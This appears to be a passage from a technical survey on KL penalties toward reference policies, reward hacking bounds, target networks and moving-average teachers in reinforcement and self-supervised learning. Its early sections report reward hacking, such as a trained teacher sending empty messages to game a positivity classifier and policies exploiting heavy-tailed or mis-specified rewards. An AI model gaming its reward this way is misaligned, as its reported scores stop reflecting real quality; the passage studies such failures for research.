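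More training data barely helps. The amount of data affects the bound only through $K(E)$, which rises as simple events stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

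The theorem matters in practice only if $\Delta$ is small compared with the divergence training allows. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 1,400 nats, far more than a typical training run allows for one reply. But spread over a million actions, that is 0.0014 nats per action, which would use up very little of a limit on the average.

A penalty might also succeed where a budget fails. If utility can rise by at most 1, a switch that uses 1,400 nats is worthwhile only when β is below 1/1,400. But if reward accumulates at every step, the gain from switching grows the longer the agent runs, while the divergence needed does not. Cohen and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their experiments. Under a constant penalty per token, an agent that had found a sufficiently rewarding strategy could ignore the penalty, while a penalty strong enough to stop it kept the agent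 from learning at all.

#### The silent teacher

They instead designed the learner to keep its total divergence from a frozen anchor within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation. The anchor was Mixtral, an open language model. The learner played a teacher in the conversation, and Mixtral also played the student. The reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive each student reply sounded.

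With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. Mixtral then tended to produce an empty student reply, which the classifier scored at a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more scored replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average divergence per token, but empty messages were no less frequent.

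Ten nats corresponds to behaviour that the original would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the learner was further from people than from Mixtral. This inference is a guess about the training text. The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that training can amplify a simple pattern while staying close to the original model, but it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons.

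*Total variation distance*, which measures the difference in probabilities instead of their ratio, would be a worse limit than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner limited this way raises the probability only of utility-maximising actions, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

#### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed remedy is to use a *pessimistic* imitator as the anchor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator assigns them 60% and 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks a person instead of acting.

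A suitable threshold makes it as likely as desired that the set contains the true demonstrator. If it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The learner's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the demonstrator and rules out anything the demonstrator would never do.

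The imitator needs continued human supervision. An earlier result shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking a human at each step have a finite sum. The probability therefore tends to zero, but it could fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, or about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

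Real imitators can err in the opposite direction from the ideal Bayesian one. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots. Each network's policy was a bell curve over possible movements. Away from the demonstrations, the curve narrowed, indicating more certainty, when it should have widened. The penalty for a given deviation grows with the inverse square of the curve's width, so a curve ten times too narrow makes the penalty a hundred times too large. This pulls the learner hard towards actions with no good basis in the demonstrations. As with the ideal imitator, the anchor is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

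### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL penalty doesn't protect against every error in the reward, even when the original model is perfectly trustworthy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how often the original model produces replies with extreme values of each. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ falls more slowly, as $x$ grows, than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

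If the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original, then for any reward target and any divergence limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays within the limit. Such a policy can be built by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of replies that score above $t$ to $c/t$, which raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more. For example, let $c = 10$ and let the original exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. With a threshold of 1,000, the learner gives extreme replies 1% of the time, and its divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it gives them 0.001% of the time for the same minimum gain, and its divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

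If true quality is light-tailed, its average must approach the original model's as the divergence approaches zero. The measured reward can then be enormous while the replies are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Changing β can't prevent it, because the rescaling constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every β and the penalised objective therefore has no maximum.

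The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. However, they expect little real gain if the trainer holds the divergence at a fixed target.

They also prove that true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. If quality follows a bell curve but the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre replies, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre replies, even though both tails are light.

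Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and 16,000 replies from a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They then searched for sequences that would fool the larger model. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the trusted model would be about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A better search might find worse cases, and other reward models may differ. A reward that can only be 0 or 1, such as a check on a mathematical answer, avoids heavy tails. Clipping a reward also avoids them, but it can cause harm. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

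A different divergence can also close the gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. In the example with the $t^{-3}$ tail, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million lowers the KL but increases the order-2 divergence from 11.5 to 18.4 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy tails that thin out faster than any power law. In their experiments, which included deliberately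 heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on a reward model, limiting higher-order divergences kept the measured reward closer to a more reliable one than limiting KL did.

### Actions and the states they lead to

The penalty usually compares the two models' action probabilities, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A learner that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original's actions, yet the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A divergence of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 actions, which in the worst case is enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome 76% likely.

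Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They use the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, the average squared probability ratio under the original, minus one. (The order-2 Rényi divergence is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$.) If the measured and true rewards have correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the original visits, then

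$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

with each gain in standard deviations of its reward under the original. With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. With a $\chi^2$ of 4 the bound is −0.25, so the learner could be worse than the original.

The choice of penalty made a large difference in the diabetes simulator. The original policy had a true score of −72,600, and a KL penalty on actions left the learner at −73,400. A $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions brought it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 that training on the true reward achieved. State-based penalties also did better in simulations of traffic and a pandemic, though the improvement was smaller in traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at its best penalty weight, as judged by the true reward, which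 a developer normally can't see. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the reply doesn't change which prompt comes next. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Measuring KL over states doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem, because the construction by Kwa and colleagues works there too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst reward that fits the assumed correlation. They train the learner against that worst case instead, and report higher worst-case scores in five environments. Their objective is similar, with a slightly smaller penalty. In the example with a $\chi^2$ of 2, their bound on the true gain is 0.20 instead of 0.19. Both guarantees apply only to a learner that stays within the states the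 original visits, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in other states.

### When the original is flawed

These guarantees only compare the learner with the original. Laidlaw and colleagues count a learner as hacking its reward only if it does worse than the original, so a learner that matches a harmful original is not counted as hacking. If 1% of the original's actions cause harm, up to 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's actions may, and a KL limit of 1 nat allows up to 36%.

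A KL penalty does little to stop training from removing a flaw. Eliminating a habit that appears in 1% of replies adds only 0.01 nats to the KL divergence from the original model. But the reward has to be lower for replies with the flaw, because the optimum leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded replies as they were in the original. Training can remove good habits just as easily. If the original adds a necessary safety warning to 1% of its replies and the reward slightly favours leaving it out, the penalty does almost nothing to preserve it.

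A developer also has to know how flawed the original is. Showing with 95% confidence that it causes a particular harm less than once in a million replies takes about three million trials in which the harm never occurs. Those trials must also resemble the situations the learner will encounter, and no such trials exist for the unprecedented events in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues.

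## Target networks and other lagged copies in reinforcement learning

A target network, unlike a reference policy, supplies the numbers that a value network learns to predict. If the value network's newest weights supplied them instead, the numbers could grow without limit.

### Bootstrapping

A value network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, the *discount*. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

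A program could play every game to the end and train the network on the total it received, but these totals arrive late and vary a lot from game to game. *Bootstrapping* replaces most of the total with an estimate. The program observes one reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the network's estimate for $s'$ stands in for everything after that:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta_{\text{a}}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

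Here $y$ is the target, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\theta_{\text{a}}$ are the weights that supply the target. The update treats $y$ as a fixed number and adjusts only the prediction.

Without a copy, $\theta_{\text{a}}$ is $\theta$. Two successive frames of a video game look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for one usually raises the estimate for the other. That raises the target, so the next update raises the estimate again. The maximum makes this worse because it picks whichever action the network currently overestimates.

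With a target network, updating the learner doesn't directly change $y$. Under periodic refresh, the learner trains on an ordinary regression problem for $M$ steps before the targets change. With an EMA copy, the targets shift slightly at every step. Both methods make the targets more stable but delay the effect of new information, which Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) call the stability-recency trade-off in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. For example, when values are stored in a table, a reward at the end of a ten-move sequence can't affect the estimate for the first move until after nine refreshes.

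### Two states and one weight

A small example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how much a lagged copy can do. It has two states and no rewards, so the true value of both states is zero. The first state always leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The network has a single weight $w$ and estimates the values as $w$ and $2w$, so its estimates are correct only when $w = 0$.

Suppose training samples both states equally often and takes its targets from a copy with weight $w_{\text{a}}$. The target is $2\gamma w_{\text{a}}$ in both states. Multiplying each state's error by its gradient (1 for the first state and 2 for the second) and averaging gives

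$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(3\gamma\, w_{\text{a}} - 2.5\, w)$$

If the copy stays frozen until the fit is complete, $w$ settles at $1.2\gamma\, w_{\text{a}}$. Each refresh therefore multiplies $w$ by 1.08 at a discount of 0.9, and by 0.96 at a discount of 0.8. The table shows $w$ after 1,000 steps, starting from $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Source of the targets | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.8 |
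|---|---|---|
| Newest weights | 400 million | 0.00004 |
| Copy refreshed every 100 steps | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| EMA copy, update rate 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.65 |

At a discount of 0.9, the copy makes $w$ grow slowly instead of explosively, but $w$ still moves away from the right answer. At 0.8, learning converges without a copy, and adding one slows it down. The boundary between divergence and convergence is a discount of 5/6 in every row, so for this problem a target network only slows the change in $w$.

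Researchers call the cause the *deadly triad*: bootstrapping, *function approximation* (estimating many values with shared weights) and *off-policy* data, which come from some behaviour other than the one being evaluated. The example diverges only when all three are present. If the targets were observed totals, they would all be zero and $w$ would shrink. If each state had its own weight, every full fit would multiply the second state's value by $\gamma$, and the first state's value would shrink with it. Equal sampling is off-policy because the process itself would leave the first state at once and stay in the second, so equal sampling visits the first state far too often. At a discount of 0.9, $w$ shrinks if fewer than a third of the samples come from the first state. Neural networks are less stable than this linear example, since bootstrapping with them can diverge even on data from the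 behaviour being evaluated.

### When a lagged copy is enough

On other problems, learning diverges without a copy but converges with one. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives conditions under which this happens. It studies *partially fitted policy evaluation*, in which the learner takes $M$ gradient steps towards the copy's targets, and then its weights replace the copy's. With $M = 1$ this is ordinary bootstrapping. As $M$ grows, it approaches a complete fit to each copy's targets.

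Their analysis follows the sequence of copies and ignores the learner in between. Apart from a term for sampling noise, each refresh multiplies the copy's expected distance from the solution by at most

$$C = F + q^{M-1}(T + F)$$

Here $T$ is the largest factor by which one ordinary update without a copy can multiply the distance, $F$ is the same factor for a complete fit, and $q$ is the share of the fitting error that remains in the slowest direction after one gradient step. Ordinary bootstrapping may diverge if $T$ is above 1. But if $F$ is below 1 and the fit converges, $q^{M-1}$ tends to zero as $M$ grows, so a large enough $M$ brings $C$ below 1. Fellows and colleagues describe this as improving the *conditioning* of the update.

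In the paper's example, $T = 1.5$ and $F = 0.85$. $C$ falls below 1 at $M = 28$ if each step leaves 90% of the fitting error, and at $M = 275$ if each step leaves 99%. The bound guarantees convergence but can be stricter than necessary, so a shorter interval may also work.

With a constant learning rate, the copies end up hovering around the solution, and a lower rate keeps them closer to it. If the rate decays towards zero, the copy no longer helps, because $M$ tiny steps towards a frozen target have almost the same effect as $M$ ordinary ones. Training with a target network will then diverge on any problem where ordinary bootstrapping does.

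Fellows and colleagues tested the theory on Baird's counterexample, a problem designed to make bootstrapping diverge. With a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.01, the estimates diverged when they refreshed the copy every 1, 5 or 10 steps, and converged at intervals of 500 or more. Baird's problem has seven states and eight weights, so the learner can match any set of targets exactly, and each complete fit multiplies the largest error by at most 0.99. In the two-state example, a single weight determines both states' estimates, and the best fit to the two targets overshoots.

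The paper also claims that adding terms to the update that vanish whenever copy and learner agree can always make the complete fit contract. The two-state example at a discount of 0.9 contradicts the practical version of this claim. When copy and learner agree, such a rule still pushes $w$ away from zero, as ordinary learning does. So if the fit to a frozen copy converges at all, it converges to a larger $w$ than the copy's. The convergence theorem covers only *policy evaluation*, the estimation of values for a fixed way of acting. An agent that learns to play keeps changing its behaviour, which changes the solution.

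### Atari games with and without the copy

The best-known early test is a table in the 2015 paper by Mnih and colleagues. They trained their program on five Atari games for 10 million frames, with and without the target network. They also tried it with and without *experience replay*, which stores past moves and trains on random samples of them. These are the best average scores:

| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
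|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

With replay in place, removing the copy lowered the score by between 17% (Enduro) and 72% (Seaquest). Removing replay but keeping the copy lowered it more in every game except Seaquest. The program still learned something without either, so the copy helped a lot on these games but wasn't necessary for learning.

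A later comparison covers more games and repeats each run with five random seeds. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) removed the target network from the same kind of program on 15 Atari games. This reduced the area under the learning curve, a measure of both learning speed and final score, by 60%. When they added *layer normalisation* to the network, removing the copy reduced the area by only 10%. All these runs used standard settings that developers had chosen for programs with a target network, so part of each gap may come from tuning.

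### What can replace the copy

Layer normalisation takes the outputs of one layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In the two-state example, a change to $w$ moves the next state's value twice as much as the value being trained, and in an ordinary network that ratio has no upper limit. Normalisation keeps the size of a layer's output within a fixed bound, however large the weights before it become, which limits how much an update can move the bootstrapped target.

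*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that bootstrapping with a network that has one sufficiently wide normalised layer converges without a target network or a replay buffer, even on off-policy data. Normalisation alone leaves a possible instability in the final layer's weights, which the proof removes with a small penalty on the size of the weights. On Baird's counterexample, most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation, and the weight penalty made little difference by itself. The penalty was unnecessary in all the paper's other experiments. Too strong a penalty would pull every estimate towards zero, so training would converge to wrong values.

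The resulting program, PQN, also does without the large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the newest moves. Its targets combine rewards over several steps with the network's estimates, so they rely less on bootstrapping, and they clearly beat one-step targets. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It needed somewhat more play to match the median score of Rainbow, a strong program that uses a target network, but did so about 50 times faster in real time. PQN changed several things at once, so this speedup doesn't measure how much the target network had slowed training.

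#### Normalising prediction and target together

*Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's output using the mean and standard deviation over the current batch. Value learning uses one batch of stored moves, which need predictions, and another of next states paired with the current policy's actions, which supply the targets. Normalising the two batches separately can shift the targets relative to the predictions.

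In *CrossNorm*, Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) computed the statistics from both batches combined. They tested this on the robot-control algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, which learned none of four simulated tasks without its target networks. With the combined statistics and still no target networks, it trained stably and outperformed the original algorithm on all four. Layer normalisation also made training stable without target networks, but the results were worse on average than with them.

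*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) passes both batches through the newest network together. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that diverges without its target network. To separate the effect of removing the target network from that of adding batch normalisation, Bhatt and colleagues gave SAC a bounded activation function, which stopped the divergence by itself, and ran it on six simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds each. Removing the target network then improved learning only slightly. With batch normalisation and the target network still in place, SAC learned nothing in half of the tasks, because the target network's stored statistics didn't match the inputs it received. SAC did best overall with batch normalisation and no target network. So the target network's delay seems to have slowed learning only slightly here, and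 most of the gain came from normalisation that the target network had obstructed.

CrossQ's large advantage in running time comes from taking fewer gradient steps rather than from removing the target network. On a simulated humanoid, CrossQ took 35 minutes, while two leading methods that make 20 gradient steps for every simulation step took about 138 minutes each. CrossQ makes one gradient step per simulation step. Plain SAC, which uses a target network, took 27 minutes.

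There is less agreement about batch normalisation in games with a fixed set of actions. Gallici and colleagues found that applying it throughout the network could lower PQN's Atari scores, and Vincent and colleagues also saw it do harm. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such failures to the choice of statistics when the program acts and when it computes targets. With better choices, PQN did about as well with batch normalisation as with layer normalisation over the course of training on 26 Atari games, and its final overall score was higher with batch normalisation.

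#### Keeping part of the copy

A target network can still help a method that is stable without one. Vincent and colleagues cite later studies in which adding a target network back improved CrossQ and another target-free method. Their own method keeps an old copy of only the last layer and uses the newest network for everything below it. On the 15 Atari games without normalisation, this cut the loss from 60% to 18%.

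They also measured how much each batch update changes the targets. A full copy stays fixed between refreshes, so the updates in between don't change the targets. With only the last layer frozen, the targets changed, but less than they did without any copy. This fits the account of a feedback loop that a copy can weaken without eliminating.

Adding more output layers let the network learn several steps of bootstrapping at once, with each layer trained on the previous one's estimates. With layer normalisation and ten output layers, the network did 6% better than the version with a full target network, using about half as many weights. The method was also tested on GPT-2, a small language model, which learned the word game Wordle from stored games. Simply removing the target network did little harm in that case, but the new method still beat the version with a full target network by more than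 5%, while removing 88 million of its 264 million weights.

Pleiss and colleagues keep the whole copy but change which examples the learner trains on. For each stored move, they compute one target from the copy and one from the newest weights, then train on the moves where the two agree most closely. They reason that an update that conflicts with the target from the newest weights is likely to be undone after the next refresh. In four simplified Atari games, they took snapshots between refreshes, and in 98% of them the learner was closer to the next copy than the current copy was. On ten full Atari games, the method raised the median peak score by 38% and added less than 4% to the running time. They say target networks are still the standard choice in value-based reinforcement learning.

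### Lagged copies of policies

An agent's policy can have a lagged copy too. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. During those steps, PPO weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, which collected the data. This corrects for the slight difference in behaviour between the two policies. A KL penalty or a clipping rule also limits how far the new policy moves from the old one.

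In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) gave these functions to separate policies. The correction has to use the policy that collected the data, but any recent policy can be the anchor. They tested this in 16 video games by holding data back before training on it. When one policy served both purposes, even a short delay hurt performance. When the correction used the old policy and the anchor was recent, performance hardly fell until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

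They then used an EMA of the learner as the anchor, with an average age of about eight gradient steps. They tuned its update rate on eight of the games, using a variant of PPO. On each of the other eight games, the EMA anchor slightly outperformed the usual one for both PPO and the variant. Their explanation is that averaging makes the anchor less noisy. The EMA anchor increased computation by 30% for PPO and 2.3% for the variant.

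An EMA anchor's age can also be set independently of the batch size. Hilton and colleagues cut the number of games running in parallel from 256 to one and adjusted the update rate to keep the anchor the same age in game steps. Together with changes to other settings, this kept the final normalised score within 0.052 of its original level. The learning rate mattered most, and the anchor's age mattered only a little. They conclude that the learner doesn't need to stay close to the policy that collected the data, provided that it doesn't change too fast. On this view, PPO's anchor limits how fast the policy changes, much as trust regions and mirror descent steps do.

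#### A chain of copies

A single recent copy does not preserve behaviour learned a million steps earlier. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) uses a chain of eight policies to retain it. The first policy acts, and the other seven only store earlier behaviour. Each is a separate network with a KL penalty for moving away from its previous version, and the penalty's weight rises fourfold from one policy to the next. The last policy changes very slowly because its penalty is weighted more than 16,000 times as heavily as the first's. Further KL terms pull each policy towards its neighbours, so new behaviour passes down the chain and old behaviour passes back up to the policy that acts.

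In the hardest test, a simulated humanoid switched between two tasks every million steps for 20 million steps. The chained agent kept improving on both. Kaplanis and colleagues also trained ordinary PPO agents with several penalty strengths and clipping limits, but none learned both tasks. This is some evidence that the chain does more than slow learning, since a stronger penalty on each update would also slow it. The chained agent also did at least as well as the others when trained on a single task.

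In another experiment, agents learned to wrestle by competing against their own latest version. An agent trained this way can learn to beat its current self but forget how to beat earlier ones. The final chained agents beat nearly all their past versions and lost narrowly to a few very late ones. PPO agents with weak fixed penalties or a self-adjusting penalty lost to a significant share of their past versions.

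Policy consolidation is the only method here designed to retain earlier behaviour, specifically skill acquired during training. Even the slowest policy in the chain can keep changing, and nothing ties the agent permanently to its initial policy. A target network constrains behaviour even less, because the agent acts on the newest weights. Vincent and colleagues cite a finding that a single batch update can change the preferred action in a significant proportion of stored states. The experiments with target networks are good evidence that a lagged copy can stabilise value estimates, but they did not test whether it keeps an agent close to its initial behaviour.

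## Moving-average teachers in image learning

An image network can learn without rewards or labels by predicting the output of a slowly averaged copy of itself. Programs that use target networks receive rewards, which tie their targets to something outside the network. The image network has no such external signal to separate good outputs from bad ones, so it can solve the task perfectly by giving the same output for every image.

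### Why a constant output solves the task

Suppose a trainer makes two *views* of a photograph of a dog by cropping it at random and altering its colours. The learner converts the first view into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. The teacher, an EMA anchor, does the same with the second view, and each training step moves the learner's output closer to the teacher's. The two views have few identical pixels, so the learner has to encode what they have in common, such as the presence of a dog.

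But the outputs also match perfectly if both networks give the same list of numbers for every image. This is collapse to a constant output. (Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe a related collapse in language models that learn from copies of themselves, where the range of reasoning narrows.)

Researchers can't detect collapse from the training loss, because the loss is lowest when the network has collapsed. They therefore freeze the trained network and use labelled images to train a linear classifier on its outputs. They usually test it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1%.

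### Mean Teacher and a few labels

Tarvainen and Valpola avoided collapse by keeping some labels, since a network with a constant output does badly on the labelled images. Their baseline was an existing method without lag, which uses the newest weights to produce both outputs under different random distortions. The table shows error rates on photographs of house numbers. The last two methods also used the unlabelled images among the 73,257 in the set.

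| Labelled images | Labels only | No lag | EMA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| 73,257 (all) | 2.75% | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The averaged teacher helped most when labels were scarce and made no difference when every image was labeled. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 4,000 labels, averaging the teacher reduced the error from 13.20% to 12.31%.

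Tarvainen and Valpola attribute the gain to better targets. A network that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its own mistakes. An average of recent weights usually predicts better than the newest weights, so its targets improve the learner, which in turn improves the average. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because training adjusts both outputs in the baseline but only the learner's output in Mean Teacher.

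### BYOL and the update rate

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained without labels in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. Their method, BYOL, adds a small network, the *predictor*, to the learner but not to the teacher. The learner's output passes through the predictor. Training then scales the result and the teacher's output to length 1 and reduces the squared distance between them. Afterwards the trainer keeps only the part of the learner that produces the representation. A standard network trained this way for 1,000 epochs (passes through the images) reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

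Grill and colleagues also varied the teacher's update rate in 300-epoch runs. In the three runs with a moving average, the rate started at the value shown and fell gradually to zero.

| Starting update rate | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (frozen at random weights) | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 69.8% |
| 0.01 | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% |
| 1 (no lag) | 0.3% |

The idea for the method came from an experiment with a frozen teacher. The teacher had random weights and scored only 1.4%, but a learner trained to predict its outputs reached 18.8%. The process can repeat with that learner as the next teacher, and making the teacher a moving average of the learner does this continuously.

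Lag alone isn't enough to prevent collapse, although the last row seems to show that it is. When Grill and colleagues kept the averaged teacher but removed the predictor, accuracy fell to 0.2%. That version is essentially Mean Teacher without labels.

#### What the predictor does

A small example shows how the predictor could help. Suppose the teacher outputs 0 for half the images and 1 for the other half. If the learner's output is constant, the predictor's lowest possible average squared error is 0.25, which it reaches by outputting 0.5 every time. If the learner's output distinguishes the two halves, the error can fall to zero. So with a good predictor and varied targets, a constant output gives the highest error.

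A constant output is ideal only if the targets are also constant. Training doesn't push the targets toward a constant, because it adjusts only the learner, and the teacher is a moving average of the learner. Grill and colleagues therefore conjecture that collapse is possible but unstable as long as the predictor stays close to its best setting. On this account, the teacher's lag matters because it makes the targets change slowly enough for the predictor to stay close to that setting.

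Without the teacher's lag, accuracy was 0.3%, but raising the predictor's learning rate brought it back to 66.5%. Computing the best linear predictor afresh for each batch also avoided collapse and reached 52.5%. So a faster predictor can largely replace a slower teacher.

### SimSiam and the blocked gradient

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the copy. In their method, SimSiam, the same weights process both views, and a predictor then processes one of the outputs. Training treats the other output as a constant when computing the weight update, just as value learning does with its targets. This is called *stop-gradient*.

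SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 epochs. When Chen and He removed only the block, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value, the outputs became constant, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. Accuracy was also 0.1% when they kept the block but removed the predictor.

SimSiam's collapse without a predictor follows from its loss. SimSiam uses each view in turn as the target and averages the two losses. Without a predictor, both losses measure the similarity of the same two outputs. Blocking the gradient into the target then exactly halves the gradient without changing its direction. This only halves the step size, so training collapses as it does without the block.

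The experiments separate the effects of three components that earlier methods combined: the teacher's lag, the blocked gradient, and the predictor that makes the two sides asymmetric. The BYOL figures below come from 300-epoch runs and the SimSiam figures from 100-epoch runs.

| Predictor | Gradient into the target | Lag | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blocked | Yes | 72.5% (BYOL) |
| Yes | Blocked | No | 0.3% (BYOL); 66.5% (BYOL with a faster predictor); 67.7% (SimSiam) |
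| Yes | Not blocked | No | 0.1% (SimSiam) |
| No | Blocked | Yes | 0.2% (BYOL) |
| No | Blocked | No | 0.1% (SimSiam) |

The second row has the same three ingredients throughout, but its results range from failure to success. BYOL's collapse without lag therefore depended on its other settings, such as the predictor's learning rate.

Combining a predictor with a blocked gradient does not always prevent collapse. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) finds that collapse also depends on the network's size relative to the data's complexity, and that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with the gradient blocked. Continual learning, in which the network trains on successive portions of the data, eliminated the collapse and restored up to 18 percentage points of SimSiam's accuracy.

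Chen and He can't fully explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. They suggest that it alternates between two problems: choosing a target representation for each image, and fitting the network to those targets. If so, the targets need not be new at every step. They tried computing the targets in advance and reusing them for 10 steps, 100 steps or a whole epoch. All three versions worked, and the 10-step and 100-step versions beat the original. Reusing targets is a form of lag, similar to periodic refresh. In another test, they used a running average of each image's outputs as its target. This version reached 55.0% without a predictor, so averaging over many views can partly replace the predictor.

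Blocking the gradient also matters outside this family. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes a small classifier of handwritten digits that learns a representation for each label as well as for each image. When the gradient wasn't blocked, the representations of different labels kept moving closer together. Blocking it kept them apart without much changing early learning, and training accuracy remained high.

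### What the lag adds to accuracy

Chen and He also trained both methods for longer.

| Epochs | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 200 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| 800 | 74.3% | 71.3% |

BYOL starts behind the method without a copy but finishes three points ahead of it, so a short experiment would have favoured the method without a copy. The two methods also differ in batch size and several other settings, so the copy's lag behind the model may account for only part of the final gap.

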